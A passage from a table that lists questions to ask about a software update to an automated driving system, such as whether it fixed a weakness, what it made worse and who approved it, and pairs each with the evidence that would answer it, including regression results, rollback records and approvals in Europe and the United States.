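| Did the update correct the weakness? | Tests on people and places absent from the training data, and failures per encounter before and after release |
| What did the update make worse? | Regression results for each group of road users, with every newly failed case |
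| Which safety claims rest on old evidence? | A list of claims with the software version and date behind each |
| Who had to approve the update? | In Europe, the manufacturer's assessment under Regulation 156 and any extended approval; in the United States, any recall report and state permits |
| Can the developer withdraw the update? | Records of a practice rollback, including the restriction that returns with the old version |
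| What would reopen the decision? | A numerical threshold, a review date and the name of the person responsible |
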